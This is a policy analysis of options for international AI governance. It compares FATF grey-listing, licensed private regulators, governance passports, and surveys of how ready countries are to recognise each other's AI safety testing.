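Economists have tried to measure what a listing costs. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found a large drop in money coming into listed countries. White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing* reports that estimate and the results of two analyses of older data. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller drop.

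| Evidence | What fell after grey-listing | Estimated drop |
|---|---|---|
| Payment messages between banks, 2004–14 | Payments received from abroad | Up to 10% |
| Bank data, 2010–15 | Banks' cross-border liabilities | About 16% |
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | 7.6% of GDP |
| *Do Warnings Change Behavior* | Banking and capital inflows | 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP |

For a country with a GDP of $20 billion, the IMF estimate would mean a loss of about $1.5 billion. The development bank's estimate would mean a loss of $65 million to $130 million a quarter, or at most about $520 million if the drop lasted a year. The two studies may cover different flows, which could explain part of the difference.

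The effect of listing is also hard to isolate, because a country may be listed when investors already have other reasons to leave. The development bank's economists partly addressed this by comparing inflows just before and after FATF published its decisions, and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This method can miss earlier losses. *Do Warnings Change Behavior* notes that firms may adjust during the evaluation, which would make the effect of the listing look smaller. In all four estimates, listing reduces inflows, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

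These studies measure the penalty but not whether it led countries to improve their controls. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so nobody can be sure how much crime the new laws prevented. Critics object that FATF rewards formal compliance, since a government can pass the required laws and then seldom use them. The 11 outcomes are meant to reveal this, but judging them takes more discretion than checking whether a law exists.

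Another criticism is that FATF burdens poorer countries, which have to build much the same institutions as rich countries with far less money. A listing can also reduce foreign investment while they do so. According to Business Now's breakdown of the IMF estimate, foreign direct investment, which includes money for factories and local companies, fell by 3% of GDP on average. Much of the harm may therefore fall on people who have nothing to do with money laundering.

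Listing also affects the money leaving a country less than the money entering it. The analysis of payment messages found no associated reduction in outflows, and the development bank found smaller and less certain effects on outflows than on inflows. This is a problem for other countries, which want protection from illegal money that passes through a listed country into their own banks.

An AI version of FATF would need a way to check how well national institutes test models. Auditors could give each institute a model with several hidden weaknesses and count how many it found. An institute that missed most of them would fail, even if its country had good laws. This test would be harder to pass through formal compliance alone than a list of required laws, and it would cost a small institute little if the auditors supplied the model and the computing power.

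A grey list would also put much less economic pressure on the United States and China than on a small country that depends on foreign capital. Such a country has good reason to fear a listing, and that might stop it from becoming a haven for AI developers. The United States and China, which are home to the leading developers and whose standards matter most, can raise far more capital themselves.

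### Private regulators that several countries license

Under another proposal, countries could share a regulator without accepting each other's decisions. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one. Each government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and the private regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve them. A regulator that failed to achieve them could lose its licence. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works for Anthropic, an AI company that such regulators would supervise.

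A private regulator could hold licences in many countries. Hadfield and Clark give the example of seven regulators that check whether facial recognition works equally well for different groups of people. Three countries decide separately which of these regulators to trust.

| Regulators | Method | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check that the training data are representative | Licensed | Licensed | Not licensed |
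| 4–6 | Test samples of the system's results | Licensed | Licensed | Licensed |
| 7 | Ask panels of people to judge test cases | Licensed | Not licensed | Licensed |

If each country licenses the regulators that companies can hire, a company can sell only where its regulator is licensed. A lenient licensing decision in one country then has no force in the others. Each country can also set its own targets for fairness, which the regulator must apply there. Companies avoid some duplicate work because the same regulator can be licensed in several countries. Poorer countries could save money by following the licensing decisions of richer ones, and could still depart from them later.

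Forum shopping could continue within each country, because companies choose their regulator. Suppose each regulator made a single decision and had an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model. A company that could secretly try every licensed regulator would get at least one pass for such a model 52% of the time in Country A, which licenses seven (1 − 0.9^7), and 34% in Country C, which licenses four. A country that licensed more regulators to encourage competition would therefore also have to make companies disclose refusals.

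Hadfield and Clark propose dealing with lax regulators by judging them on outcomes. This could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to count. It is less convincing for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because a careless regulator could have a perfect record for years if nobody had tried to make one. For this case, Hadfield and Clark propose that an expert group assess whether a private regulator's tests justify high confidence in a model. That is reasonable, but the quality of the regulation would then depend on the experts' judgment, which could differ between countries.

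Hadfield and Clark also acknowledge that two or three developers may be too few to support several competing regulators, a serious problem for frontier models. Private regulators might help their customers cheat, and governments might neglect to supervise the regulators. Hadfield and Clark cite as an example the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were shielded from liability and had no formal government oversight.

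The proposal would not require the United States and China to agree on standards, since each could license private regulators that met its own goals. If either country didn't require companies to hire a private regulator, its companies would still have to hire one to sell in countries that did. A country outside the scheme therefore couldn't lower the standard for products sold elsewhere, but its companies could still develop a dangerous model or publish its weights.

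### Portable records and a common core of standards

Marwala's article for UNU proposes combining mutual recognition of core safety standards with "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained, tested and monitored a model. A developer would need one to enter a market. Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely. The proposal instead follows the example of shipping containers, which made trade easier once everyone used the same sizes.

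A passport could save a lot of repeated work. A Kenyan regulator that received a British test's prompts, settings and scores could check whether the test suited Kenyan users and repeat only the parts it doubted. Smaller developers would benefit too because, as Marwala points out, they can't afford lawyers for dozens of different regulatory systems.

The passport would make forum shopping harder only if it included failed tests and refused applications. Someone other than the developer would also have to verify the record, for reasons the gaps in Boeing's paperwork for the 737 MAX showed. Marwala suggests that international institutions help design the verification, but doesn't say who would carry it out or what the penalty would be for a false record.

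Marwala wants countries to align their laws with technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), so that countries with few experts don't have to write their own. But Hadfield and Clark examined ISO's standard for managing AI systems and found that it mainly prescribes procedures. A company must adopt a policy, set objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but it decides most of the technical details itself. Two companies could therefore both meet the standard even if one had much weaker safeguards.

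More exact standards are possible, but they may be harder to share. A Chinese technical standard described by Hadfield and Clark requires developers to have at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Another country could easily compare such figures with its own. But Chinese law also requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values", so few democracies would accept a pass on the whole test. They might accept the results for questions about weapons or fraud if they could see those results separately.

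A developer could hold a passport even if its government had not joined the scheme. An American company that wanted to sell in member countries would submit its records there. Its government could still forbid it from handing over the sensitive parts, much as the White House asked companies in September 2026 to delay British testing. Members would then have to accept an incomplete passport or do without the model. A Chinese developer could face the same obstacle.

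### How many countries are ready for mutual recognition

Any form of recognition requires countries to be able to test a product, report problems and act on foreign evidence. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, using public information through August 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote most of it, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge.

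| Capacity | Countries with "relatively stable arrangements" |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Taking part in international bodies and sharing test methods | More than half |
| Independent verification and continuing review | More than 40% |
| Attempts to break safeguards, and tests of whole systems | Fewer than 40% |
| Mutual recognition, dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement | Fewer than 30% |
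| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |

Fewer than 30% of 24 countries means seven at most. However, the score for mutual recognition depends mainly on enforcement. A country can reach the second-highest of five tiers, which counts as relatively stable, without an agreement to recognise certificates. It needs a joint investigation with another country, a ruling on a foreign AI provider, and either a complaints channel or a procedure for reviewing foreign services.

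A country could even have joined an international accreditation agreement and signed an AI cooperation agreement with a foreign regulator, and still be in the lowest tier if it had done nothing else on the list. The published results do not count these agreements separately, so the number of countries with the necessary agreements is unknown. It could be well above seven, but few of those countries have put cross-border cooperation into practice.

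The assessment may also understate what countries can do, because it treats an arrangement as missing if the researchers found no public evidence of it. But its sample leans toward high-income countries, which were better prepared overall. It has 13 of them and only three countries from the two lowest income groups, so a worldwide count would probably find a smaller share of countries ready for recognition.

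Countries would also have to agree on which models to test. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions define the models their rules cover. Fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces, and only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold. The same model could therefore need a test in one country and fall outside the rules in another. The 20 jurisdictions mostly regulate the same subjects in similar terms, which gives them a starting point for agreement, but they differ in almost everything else.

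### Starting with a few countries

The World Internet Conference recommends that countries begin by comparing methods and testing models together, and only gradually explore mutual recognition of results. They could start with particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, fraud and biological weapons. This gradual approach fits the results of the government institutes' joint tests, in which the same model got different scores from different teams. Countries have little to lose by joining, since they would still make their own decisions, but for the same reason a country that never improved its testing would face no penalty.

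Trager and colleagues suggest that a smaller group of allies could set stricter standards among themselves. Allies share secrets more readily and can agree faster, and they could admit other countries later. The group could also make recognition conditional on peer audits like those for IT security certificates. But countries with no say in the standards may see them as illegitimate and ignore them.

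Separate groups could also form around the two leading powers. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include safe and fair AI development. If the organisation and a group of American allies each recognised only their own members' tests, a developer might choose between two sets of standards instead of dozens. That would be simpler for companies, but each group might keep its rules lenient to stop developers from choosing the other.

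A group without China could still test Chinese open-weight models, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3. If the United States stayed out, the members would depend, as Britain does, on American developers and their government for access to the leading closed models. They could still pool their experts and refuse to buy models they hadn't been able to test. Refusing together would put more pressure on a developer, which can more easily give up sales in one country than in ten.
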